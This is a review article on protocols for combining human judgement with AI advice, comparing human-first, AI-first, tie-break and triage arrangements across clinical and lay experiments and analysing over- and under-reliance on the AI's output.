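# Protocols for AI-assisted decisions: who judges first, what is recorded, and what the evidence shows

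## What a decision protocol for people and AI specifies

A decision support system is software that gives a person a score, a recommendation or information to use in making a decision. Doctors, judges and child protection workers use such systems. A decision protocol is a fixed set of rules for using the software. It specifies who judges and when, what information the person and the software each receive, how people settle disagreements and what they record. Two hospitals can use the same software under quite different protocols.

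Suppose a radiologist is reading a chest scan for signs of a tumour, and an AI system has given the same scan a score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The quality of the decision depends on her skill, the quality of the score, and how her judgment and the score are combined, which can be done in at least six ways.

### One doctor, one score, six protocols

Under a human-first protocol, the radiologist studies the scan and records a judgement before she sees the AI's score; she may then revise. Under an AI-first protocol, she sees the score before she has formed a judgement. The score can also stay on the screen beside the scan throughout, which researchers call concurrent advice. In practice this mostly works like AI-first, because she can see the score while she is still deciding, and the literature does not separate the two cleanly. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), which lists the modes common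 in clinical studies, uses "AI-first" for systems that present the case and the prediction together. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses it for any workflow in which the recommendation comes before the human decision. Anyone comparing studies therefore has to check what participants saw and when, rather than rely on the label.

Alerting the radiologist only when the software disagrees with her is closer to human-first, because she records her judgement before the software compares it with its own result. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) describes two more variants, advice on demand and advice after a delay. All of these are versions of "AI as advisor", the term for any arrangement in which the AI makes a recommendation and one person accepts or rejects it.

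In a tie-break protocol, the radiologist and the AI judge each scan separately, and the radiologist gets no advice from the AI. If they agree, their judgment stands. If they disagree, a second radiologist decides. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) takes its title from this procedure. In triage, the AI scores each scan before any radiologist opens it, and the score determines how much human attention the scan gets. For example, a scan with a low score might go to one reader and a scan with a high score to two. The readers may never see the score.

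### Two errors that accuracy adds together

Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Both terms describe what happened in a particular case, whereas automation bias and anchoring are tendencies that contribute to such cases. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it against other evidence. Anchoring is the tendency for the first judgement a person sees to pull their later judgements towards it. Usage varies somewhat. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) use "automation bias" only for the uncritical acceptance of an AI's false alarms, and call the uncritical acceptance of its false reassurances "automation complacency".

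A radiologist can anchor on the AI's score or on her own judgement, depending on which comes first. If she sees the score first, she may rely on it too much. If she records her own judgement first, she may stick to it even when the AI is right. Changing the order can therefore replace one kind of error with the other and leave the total number of errors about the same.

Overall accuracy cannot show such a trade. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven clinical data sets that record the clinician's unaided judgement, the AI output and the final decision for every case. In one, clinicians assessed possible inflammatory lesions in capsule endoscopy of the small bowel, with a simulated AI. In another, the experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of colorectal lesions with a real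 AI tool. Final accuracy was 80% in both. The table counts only the decisions where the clinician's unaided judgement differed from the AI's, because following the advice changes nothing when they agree.

| | Clinician ends with the AI's answer | Clinician keeps the unaided answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Correct decision: 184 capsule, 827 colorectal | Under-reliance: 350 capsule, 251 colorectal |
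| AI wrong | Over-reliance: 61 capsule, 540 colorectal | Correct decision: 336 capsule, 954 colorectal |

In the capsule data, clinicians rejected correct advice in 66% of the cases where it would have corrected them and accepted wrong advice in 15% of the cases where they had been right. The corresponding figures for the colorectal data are 23% and 36%. A manager who saw only the two 80% figures would treat the two groups alike, although the capsule group mostly ignores good advice and the colorectal group is much more likely to accept bad advice.

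Campagner and colleagues class all seven studies as human-first, but the endoscopists in the colorectal study diagnosed the clips unaided in one session and watched them again with the AI's diagnosis on the screen at least two weeks later. Some of the changes between sessions are probably ordinary inconsistency rather than effects of the AI, since in 245 decisions the endoscopist ended up right although both the earlier diagnosis and the AI had been wrong.

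An experiment on face matching shows a different error that a protocol can conceal. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people recruited online whether two photographs showed the same person, and compared two ways of giving them the answer of an AI that was right 92.5% of the time:

1. With concurrent advice, the AI's answer stood beside the photographs and the participant gave one answer.
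2. With an alert on disagreement, the participant first answered alone. The AI's answer appeared only if it contradicted that first answer, and the same participant then gave a final one. The researchers recorded both answers and the participant's confidence in the final one.

Over-reliance fell from 2.12% of decisions with concurrent advice to 0.9% with the alert, and under-reliance fell from 5.58% to 4.01%. But in a further 1.92% of decisions under the alert, the participant and the AI had made the same mistake, so no alert appeared. Counting those cases, wrong answers that matched the AI's were more common with the alert (2.82%) than without it. Overall accuracy under the alert was 93.17%, not significantly different from concurrent advice. The participants were lay people doing a low-stakes task, so the rates will not carry over to a hospital. But in any setting, a protocol that acts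 only on disagreement, including the tie-break protocol, cannot catch an error that the person and the AI share.

### Why the presence of a human is not enough

A common safeguard is to give a person the final say, and laws such as the EU AI Act require human oversight. For some years, the main evidence on whether the person improves the decision was a meta-analysis of older systems, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. It expressed the 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation.

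On average, human–AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74), which Vaccaro and colleagues call "augmentation". The combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not achieve "synergy", a gain over both. In more than 95% of the systems examined, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so having a person decide last did not, on average, prevent this shortfall.

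The average includes both gains and losses. People working with the AI did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55% and people with the AI reached 69%, four points below the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people alone reached 81% and people with the AI reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that the difference arises because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to distrust the advice.

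Even a person with good judgement needs to add something the AI lacks. Steyvers and Kumar distinguish two cases in which a person and an AI together fail to outperform each of them working alone. In the first, they could have succeeded if the person had relied on the AI in the right cases. In the second, they could not have, because the gap in accuracy was too wide or their errors overlapped too much. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds an extreme version of the second case in a theoretical model: when the person and the AI draw on largely the same information, the best arrangement is always either the person alone or the AI alone, not the person assisted by the AI.

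These findings do not show that a hospital should remove the radiologist. Vaccaro and colleagues measured performance only on the outcomes that researchers had chosen, and law or ethics may rule out full automation even where AI alone performs better on average. In those cases, the relevant comparison is between people with AI and people alone, and people with AI performed better on average.

Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis in October 2026 for generative AI only, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), though the second result rests on only 171 comparisons. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each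 stage, so the exact values are less certain than those of 2024. In both analyses, results also varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to how any particular protocol will perform.

The experiments may also have been too unfavourable to human–AI teams. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study consisted of one session with about 30 cases and no feedback, which gave participants little chance to find out when the AI fails. Synergy tended to be higher with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), but neither value was credibly different from zero, and no experiment had varied feedback deliberately.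 Building feedback into a protocol is therefore a plausible idea that has not yet been tested.

### When a pair beats both of its members

Meta-analyses report how often synergy occurs, while Campagner and colleagues worked out the conditions it requires. Their notation gives each decision three digits, for the person's first judgement, the AI output and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. P(101), for example, is the share of cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right.

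Suppose that agreement stands, so that the final decision can depart from the AI's answer only where the person disagreed and prevailed. Such a departure from the AI recommendation is an override. Every override of a wrong output gains one correct decision over the AI alone, and every override of a right output loses one. The pair therefore beats the AI exactly when

P(101) > P(010),

which Campagner and colleagues call human correction. By the same reasoning, the pair beats the person exactly when the AI moves her from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong:

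P(011) > P(100),

which they call algorithmic correction. Synergy requires both. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, human correction is enough by itself. Such an AI is right in more than half of the disagreements, so P(010) + P(011) > P(100) + P(101), and combining this with P(101) > P(010) yields the other inequality. Accuracy alone settles neither condition. What counts is who prevails in the disagreements, and the protocol has a large say in that.

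Synergy appeared in three of the seven data sets: spinal fractures on X-rays, ulcerative colitis and the colorectal lesions. In all three, the clinicians alone were slightly or moderately more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and algorithmic correction held but human correction did not. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes clinicians less ready to correct it.

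Their own counts fit a different explanation better. In the four data sets without synergy, clinicians who had been right kept their judgment against a wrong AI about 85% to 91% of the time, so there was little erosion. In the colorectal data, where clinicians and AI together did better than either alone, the figure was only 64%. The problem in the four data sets was that clinicians who had been wrong rejected correct advice in 59% to 84% of cases. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which compares AI as advisor with the tie-break protocol, similarly concludes that people distinguish too poorly between right and wrong advice and, overall, rely on it too little. Reducing over-reliance would therefore have helped little in those four data sets. Seven reanalysed studies, five of them with simulated AI, cannot establish how general this is, but they are a good reason to find out which error clinicians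 are making before changing the protocol.

All the counts above require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, which many arrangements never collect. If the radiologist sees the score first and then agrees with it, nobody can tell afterwards whether she reached the same view independently or deferred to the score.

Four choices are enough to describe a protocol and compare it with another. The first is whether the person or the AI judges first, or whether they judge separately. The second is what each side sees and when. The third is how a disagreement is settled, whether by the same person, a second person or a fixed rule. The fourth is what is recorded, which may be only the final decision or may also include the first judgement, the AI output and, once known, the right answer.

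## Human first or AI first: experiments with readers of scans and heart traces

Experiments that varied who judges first have given conflicting results, even among doctors reading medical images. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear result in favour of AI-first from two experiments in which doctors received advice from a simulated AI. In one, 12 radiologists judged whether 240 knee MRI scans showed an abnormality, with an AI that was right 80% of the time. In the other, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), traces of the heart's electrical activity, with an AI that was right 70% of the time.

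In the human-first order, readers recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while in the AI-first order they saw the AI's diagnosis together with the case. The reader settled any disagreement, and the online questionnaire recorded every answer. Cabitza and colleagues also varied whether readers saw an explanation of the AI's diagnosis. On half of the knee scans, a heat map marked the regions that most influenced the diagnosis. For the ECGs, readers saw a written explanation after the AI's diagnosis and could then revise their answer once more. Each radiologist worked in both orders, on different scans, but each ECG reader worked in only one.

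| Accuracy | Knee MRI: less expert / more expert | ECG: novices / experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 77% / 81% | 45% / 66% |
| Human-first | 84% / 85% | 63% / 68% |
| Human-first with explanation | 73% / 80% | 67% / 69% |
| AI-first | 81% / 85% | 83% / 82% |
| AI-first with explanation | 83% / 86% | 82% / 82% |

The AI-first protocol was significantly more accurate in both experiments, with a medium effect on the scans and a large one on the ECGs. The AI-first ECG readers also did much better than the AI alone.

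The MRI result is weaker than it looks, because the whole advantage of AI-first comes from the scans with heat maps, and no comparison between two individual conditions was significant. Without heat maps, the average weighted by the size of the two groups of radiologists was about 85% for human-first and 84% for AI-first. With heat maps, it was about 78% and 85%.

The ECG difference is too large to dismiss but a little hard to believe. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 traces. To reach 83%, the AI-first novices had to accept practically all of those answers and still correct the AI on more than 40% of the other six. Novices in the human-first group, working unaided, were right on 45% of all traces. The AI-first novices would therefore have had to accept nearly all the correct advice while the wrong advice barely reduced their accuracy. That is possible, but nobody measured how well they read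 ECGs without help, so the group may also have contained better readers by chance.

Cabitza and colleagues conjecture that a doctor who has already recorded a diagnosis clings to it, even when the AI is right. The experiments give at most moderate support for showing the AI's answer early to readers who are much less accurate than the AI. Cabitza and colleagues still recommend having doctors judge before they see the AI's answer at the start of a deployment and at intervals afterwards, because this records what doctors would have decided alone and so can reveal a loss of skill.

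### Veterinary radiologists anchor on the AI, or ignore it

A real AI tool produced a much smaller difference in accuracy. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars to check each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and put a red flag beside those that scored at least 60%.

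1. Under AI-first (11 readers), the X-ray, scores and flags appeared together. The reader marked each finding present or absent and noted whether a colleague should give a second opinion.
2. Under human-first (8 readers), the reader did all of this without the AI, then clicked a button to reveal the scores and flags, and could revise.

The reader made the final decision in both orders. The software recorded the final answers and the time spent. In the human-first order, it also recorded the reader's first answers.

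The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings that scored close to 60%, the threshold for flagging, because those just above and just below it differ little except for the flag. AI-first readers marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it. For human-first readers, the figures were 25% and 40%. The flag had about twice the effect when readers saw it from the start. But the order hardly mattered for findings that needed immediate care. AI-first readers marked 67% of the flagged ones as present, and human-first readers marked 65%. Fogliato and colleagues think the readers may have worked harder on these findings.

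Final accuracy was 91% under AI-first, 90% under human-first and 94% for the AI alone. These figures mean little, because only 7% of the findings were present and a reader who marked everything absent would have scored 93%. A more useful comparison is limited to findings on which radiologists normally agree, and separates the cases by whether the AI was right. AI-first readers scored 96% when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 66% for human-first readers. At face value, AI-first gains two points on good advice and loses four on bad advice, so it is more accurate overall only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

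Human-first readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues put this at 5% of the findings where the reader's first answer had differed from the AI's. Human-first readers found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for AI-first readers, and rated it 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2. Yet the two groups took about the same time, averaging 189 and 191 seconds per image.

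The order also seems to have changed which findings readers doubted. When a reader marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, AI-first readers wanted a second opinion in 11% of cases and human-first readers in 6%. When both the reader and the AI marked the finding, AI-first readers wanted one in 1% of cases and human-first readers in 3%. Agreement with the AI may have reassured the AI-first readers, even though seeing its output first had partly caused that agreement.

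The experiment tested 19 readers on single images with no clinical history, so it cannot settle which order is more accurate. It reasonably supports a narrower rule that a hospital choosing human-first should check whether readers ever revise their judgments after seeing the AI's advice, because if none do, the hospital is paying for advice that nobody uses.

### Explanations that raise trust without raising accuracy

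Explaining an AI's answer to a doctor can leave the doctor's accuracy unchanged or reduce it. Cabitza and colleagues call this the "white-box paradox", a white box being a system whose workings the user can inspect. It is a paradox because seeing why an AI reached its answer would seem to help a doctor spot a wrong one. The likely reason is that an explanation makes advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is right.

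Their human-first results fit this account. Radiologists who had been right switched to the AI's wrong answer significantly more often when it came with a heat map. The written explanations had the same effect on ECG readers, who believed the AI had produced them. A cardiologist had written them and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or irrelevant. The ECG readers also accepted correct advice more often, and their accuracy rose slightly.

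The evidence that explanations raised trust is stronger than the evidence that they lowered accuracy. Their overall effect on accuracy was not significant in either experiment, and the drop appeared only with heat maps in the human-first protocol. Cabitza and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not make them more accurate. A hospital should not count an explanation as a safeguard against over-reliance until it has tested it alongside incorrect AI advice.

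### Five protocols compared on four tasks

Both orders assume that the person who decides should see the AI's answer. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, dropped that assumption and compared five protocols:

1. Under "foreclosure", one person decides without any AI.
2. "Traditional" support is AI-first, with the case and the AI's answer shown together.
3. "Inhibition" here means human-first.
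4. "Displacement" is the tie-break protocol, in a version where the second person settles a disagreement without seeing either earlier answer.
5. Under "replacement", the AI decides alone.

The comparison uses data from 14 radiologists reading knee MRI scans, 44 ECG readers, 16 orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees assessing endoscopy videos. The researchers recorded the AI's answers and the participants' final answers in every case. When participants judged a case before seeing the AI's answer, the researchers also recorded their first answers.

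| Accuracy | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI-first | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Human-first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Tie-break (computed) | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Cabitza and colleagues conclude that no single protocol is best for every task. The tie-break protocol performed best on three tasks, though its lead over human-first on the X-rays was not significant, and AI-first performed best on the ECGs. The ECG result probably does not independently confirm the 2023 result, because both involve the same hospital, number of readers, number of traces and AI accuracy. The knee experiment also closely resembles the earlier one.

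The researchers calculated the tie-break protocol's result from recorded answers; no one worked under the protocol itself. They drew one participant's answer at random, compared it with the AI's and, if the two differed, drew another participant's answer to the same case. The other figures come directly from people's answers or the AI's output. Calculating the tie-break result this way is reasonable because nobody sees the AI's advice under that protocol, but it doesn't capture how people would behave if they knew the rules. A first reader might take less care knowing that the AI is also checking the scan.

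The failure on the ECGs has a simple explanation. Suppose that each person is right with probability H and the AI with probability A, that their errors are independent, and that there are two possible answers. The tie-break protocol is then right with probability

HA + H[H(1 − A) + (1 − H)A].

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second is the chance that they disagree, multiplied by the chance that the second person is right. Rearranging shows that the protocol beats the AI alone exactly when

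H² / (H² + (1 − H)²) > A.

The left side is the probability that two people who agree are right. This probability matters because the protocol can depart from the AI's answer only when two people agree against it. For the knee radiologists it is 0.91, well above the AI's accuracy of 0.80. For the ECG readers it is 0.58, below the AI's accuracy of 0.70, so adding a second weak reader could not help them.

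The 2025 paper also offers a chart for choosing a protocol from three numbers: the accuracy of the people, the accuracy of the AI, and "appropriate reliance", roughly how often people take the right advice and reject the wrong advice. The chart gave the best protocol on all four tasks, but the numbers used came from those same tasks. The paper's formula for human-first accuracy is too inaccurate for choosing a protocol in a hospital. With the published values, it predicts about 77% on the spinal X-rays, where the orthopaedists reached 88%, and about 78% on the ECGs, where the readers reached 66%. The paper gives moderate support to a simpler rule, which is that before adopting any protocol, a hospital should collect independent answers from readers and the AI on local cases and work out what a tie-break would have achieved.

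### Eight ways to combine two radiologists and an AI

An earlier paper, *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols* (Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza, 2021), used this method to compare ways of settling disagreements. Twelve radiologists each judged 427 knee MRI scans without AI, and recorded how confident they were and how complex each case seemed. The researchers left out the most and least accurate radiologists, then combined the answers of the other ten, who were right 81% of the time on average, with those of an AI model that was right 82% of the time. The benchmark was a stronger model that was right 85% of the time.

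In all eight protocols a radiologist judged first, the AI acted as second reader where the rules called for one, and another radiologist might follow. They differed in when the next reader came in and how the answers counted:

- Under simple majority, the third reader judged only if the first two disagreed. This reached 87.7%.
- Weighting the votes by each reader's accuracy also gave 87.7%, and weighting them by confidence gave 87.8%.
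- A "cautious" rule let the more confident of the first two decide if the gap in confidence was wide and the case seemed simple, and otherwise called the third reader. It reached 86.0%.
- A "presumptuous" rule let the more confident of the two decide every case, with a third reader only for ties in confidence. It reached 82.4%.
- Checking only the scans that the first reader had called abnormal gave 85.1%, and checking only those called normal gave 83.4%. A third reader settled any disagreement.
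- A final rule also checked only the scans called normal, but let the second reader's answer stand. It caught 95% of the abnormal knees, but cleared only 70% of the normal ones and reached 81.3% overall.

The radiologists' answers, confidence and complexity ratings came from an online exercise rather than clinical work, and the results of all eight protocols were computed afterwards. No radiologist saw the AI's answer or knew that a colleague disagreed. The figures therefore show how accurate each protocol was when applied to recorded answers, and only live use can show whether teams would achieve the same accuracy. The five-point gap between simple majority and the presumptuous rule is still a good reason not to let the more confident party settle a disagreement.

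### Making the user slow down

A designer who wants one person to keep the final say can instead use cognitive forcing functions, which make the AI's advice harder to accept without thinking. Examples include requiring the user to answer first, giving advice only on request and making the user wait for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested forcing functions with lay participants in 2021. According to Fogliato and colleagues, people in that experiment relied less on wrong advice when they had to answer first, but forcing functions also reduced their trust in the assistant and their willingness to work with it. Fogliato and colleagues also report that such designs have generally improved performance but taken extra time.

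They found no delay in their own experiment, so any delay probably depends on the task and on how seriously people reconsider. The drop in acceptance looks more consistent, and it matters because doctors will soon stop using a tool they find useless, however well its design protects them from its errors.

Slowing people down also addresses only over-reliance on AI, not under-reliance. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, which a forced first answer might help with. But people also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own information. Making them commit to that information first could make this worse. The 2025 results are consistent with this, since readers of knee scans, ECGs and endoscopy videos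 who judged first remained less accurate than the AI alone. A forcing function is therefore worth its drawbacks only where over-reliance is the main problem.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A person who judges a case can also decline to answer, and most experiments on order do not measure this. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people recruited online six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The protocol had three variants:

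1. Without AI, the participant answered or declined.
2. With AI on request, the participant could ask for the AI's answer to any question, and then answered or declined.
3. With automatic AI, the AI's answer appeared unasked, and the participant then answered or declined.

The researchers recorded each response and, in one experiment, the participant's confidence. In three of the five experiments, they paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for declining to answer. They chose the questions because the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time.

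| Experiment | AI access | Answers withheld without AI | Answers withheld with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request | 17% (21% with payment) | 1% (2% with payment) |
| 3 | On request | 32% (41% with payment) | 2% (8% with payment) |
| 4 | Automatic | 35% (39% with payment) | 1% (7% with payment) |

When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with access to it answered 9.2% correctly. The wrong advice must therefore have replaced some right answers, as well as supplying answers where people would otherwise have given none. One experiment also measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 100. Payment made people ask for the AI's answer less often and raised their accuracy, but they still withheld answers far less often than people without AI.

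Sensible reliance on a good tool may explain the drop, though Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot, because the AI was almost always wrong. The participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Someone who has found that chatbots usually get film trivia right has good reason to answer after consulting one, even with money at stake, since answering pays whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Newer models, such as GPT-5.5, often got most of these questions right. The experiments show that access to an answer nearly eliminates withholding when the answer is bad, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. IBM Think reported, in an interview with Capraro, that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed and that it tested no specific safeguards.

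Having to ask for advice did little to discourage people from seeking it. Without payment, participants in the third experiment asked for advice on more than five of the six questions, and they withheld an answer about as rarely as when the advice appeared automatically. No variant made people record a first answer, so nobody knows whether a person who had already written "I don't know" would have kept that answer. A human-first form that offers "uncertain" as an answer is a sensible precaution because it would at least record the doubt for a colleague to see, but no experiment here has tested it.

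### Why the order results conflict

The results conflict partly because the gap in accuracy between the AI and the reader varied. AI-first pulls decisions towards the AI's answer, which helps most when the AI is much more accurate than the reader. ECG novices were right 45% of the time alone, while their AI was right 70% of the time, and they did 20 points better under AI-first than under human-first. The knee radiologists were about as accurate as their AI, and without heat maps the order made almost no difference.

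Reader skill matters partly for the same reason, but it cannot fully explain the results. The ECG experts were nearly as accurate alone as the AI, yet they still scored 14 points higher in the AI-first order. The veterinary radiologists were less accurate than their AI, yet the order changed their overall accuracy by only one point.

The type of task probably explains some of this. ECG readers wrote their diagnosis in free text, so the AI could suggest a condition they had not thought of, and checking a named diagnosis is easier than producing one. The veterinary radiologists only marked listed findings as present or absent, and so few findings were present that overall accuracy could not change much. This explanation remains a guess because no experiment has varied the type of task while holding the rest constant.

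Every human-first reader could revise their first answer, but the veterinary radiologists treated theirs as nearly final, perhaps because revising meant reopening a long list they had just completed. The orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays also answered first, yet their accuracy rose from 79% to 88% with an AI that was no more accurate than they were. So people who answer first can still learn from the AI, and a designer may be able to encourage this by making revision easy. A separate trial has compared the two orders for doctors consulting a language model, which gives advice as text rather than as a flag or a score.

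A hospital cannot tell from these experiments which order would suit it, but it can test its own readers and AI. A few weeks of human-first work on cases with known outcomes would show how accurate each is, and whether the readers more often accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. If they mostly reject correct advice, AI-first is worth trying, with occasional unaided cases to check that they can still read accurately without the AI.

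## Doctors and language models: two orders of consultation compared in a trial

A flag marks a spot on an X-ray, while a language model can read a whole case history, propose diagnoses and answer questions about them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to such a model makes physicians better at diagnosis. In late 2023 they randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The protocol left most things to the physician:

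1. Every physician worked through written cases based on real patients, with the usual resources to hand, such as Google and the clinical reference UpToDate.
2. Half of them could also consult GPT-4 through ChatGPT, whenever and however they liked. No rule settled who judged first.
3. The physician decided what to do with the advice. The researchers kept the answers and the chat transcripts.

For each case, physicians gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the answer came from. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

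The physicians had a tool that outscored them by a wide margin, but it raised their scores by about two points. The tool's 92% score should be read with caution because it comes from three runs through six cases, using a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand, while the physicians wrote their own prompts. Goh and colleagues suggested training physicians to write better prompts or building a tested prompt into the software.

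### A model that compares its answer with the doctor's

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) took the second route in *From Tool to Teammate*. They used a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, to turn a chat with GPT-4 into a structured consultation without retraining the model. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, completed 254 cases this way. The cases and scoring were the same as in the earlier trial.

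Under the AI-first protocol (27 physicians, 108 cases):

1. The physician pasted the case into the system, which returned five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps.
2. The physician read these and wrote an answer, with the option of asking for a comparison of the two views and discussing it.
3. The physician submitted a final answer.

Under the human-first protocol, which Everett and colleagues call "AI as second opinion" (43 physicians, 146 cases):

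1. The physician answered in full using conventional resources.
2. The physician pasted the case and those answers into the system together. The system prompt told the model to analyse the case independently first, and then to compare.
3. The physician could discuss the result, and then had to revise or keep each original answer.

The comparison, which the researchers call a synthesis, was a table listing every candidate diagnosis, whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, and a short critique of the evidence for and against it. In both orders, the physician settled any disagreement. The researchers recorded the conversations and final answers, but only the human-first order produced a record of what the physician thought without AI.

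### How much the doctors gained

Physicians scored an average of 75% with conventional resources, 82% with the human-first order and 85% with the AI-first order. The gains of 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) and 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) over conventional resources were both statistically significant. Very low scores also became rarer.

Nearly half of the human-first gain came from the final diagnosis and next steps, which account for only 4 of the scale's 19 points but matter most to a patient. After consulting the AI, physicians improved on these items in 52 cases and did worse in 12 (8%). The improvements totaled 102 points and the losses 13, with all but one of the losses being a single point. That is a good ratio, but the scores can't be used to tell which of the 12 errors would have hurt someone.

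The 75% baseline is the average of the human-first physicians' own first answers, because no separate group worked without AI. Their gain is therefore a before-and-after comparison, which may overstate the benefit of AI. Having to go back over a case may well raise a physician's score by a few points even without AI. The physicians also knew that help was coming and may have put less effort into their first answers. This second concern is smaller, since the physicians without GPT-4 in the earlier trial scored 74% on the same cases. Separating the effect of review from that of AI would have required a group that reviewed its answers without AI.

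The journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), credits the gains to the customised workflow because the model alone scored about the same in both trials while only the second set of physicians improved. But the physicians also differed, with 39% in the second trial already using generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the first. Ordinary chat access also helped in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial that ran from late 2023 to April 2024. In that trial, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about managing patients, and those with plain ChatGPT access scored higher than those without. The customised workflow may well have helped, but nobody has compared it directly with an ordinary chatbot.

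The score for the AI alone is 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The discussion gives a median of 89.5%, so the abstract probably rounds the median and reports it alongside averages for the physicians. If so, the AI led the AI-first physicians by about two points rather than five. On either figure, physicians with AI did not score higher than the AI alone. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, but with only 30 AI answers to score, they could easily have missed one.

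### Three points between the orders

Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 3.0 points higher than those who made their own judgment first, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so this result is compatible with either no difference or an AI-first advantage large enough to matter to a hospital.

On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point on the four-point part of the scale. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.026). The evidence is weaker than this p-value implies, because this was one of several secondary results and the test treated cases as independent even though each physician contributed three or four.

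The way physicians were randomised weakens the result further. They joined online sessions in groups of up to five, and everyone in a session got the same order. The trial therefore randomised perhaps 15 or 20 sessions rather than 70 individuals, and the groups came out uneven. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston supplied 56% of the AI-first physicians and 35% of the human-first ones. The main analysis accounted for differences between physicians but not between sessions. Everett and colleagues call the findings "hypothesis-generating" in the published version, but not in the preprint.

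An AI-first advantage would also be hard to interpret without a record of unaided answers. The AI-first physicians scored close to the AI alone, as they would if they had mostly adopted its answers. They may also have abandoned good ideas more often than the human-first physicians did, with no record to show it.

Answering first did not make physicians in this trial cling to their answers, though it seems to have had that effect on the veterinary radiologists in the imaging experiment, who changed fewer than 1% of theirs. Fourteen of the 43 human-first physicians wrote nothing to the AI beyond the required input, yet all 14 still changed something. A plausible cause is that the form required them to decide whether to keep or revise what they had written. Human-first cases took slightly longer, averaging 688 seconds compared with 631 for AI-first cases. The difference was significant only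 after the researchers excluded six physicians who had departed from the instructions.

On this evidence, a hospital has no strong reason to prefer either order for its accuracy. Having the doctor judge first takes about a minute longer per case, but it leaves a record of the doctor's unaided judgement, which is worth the extra time.

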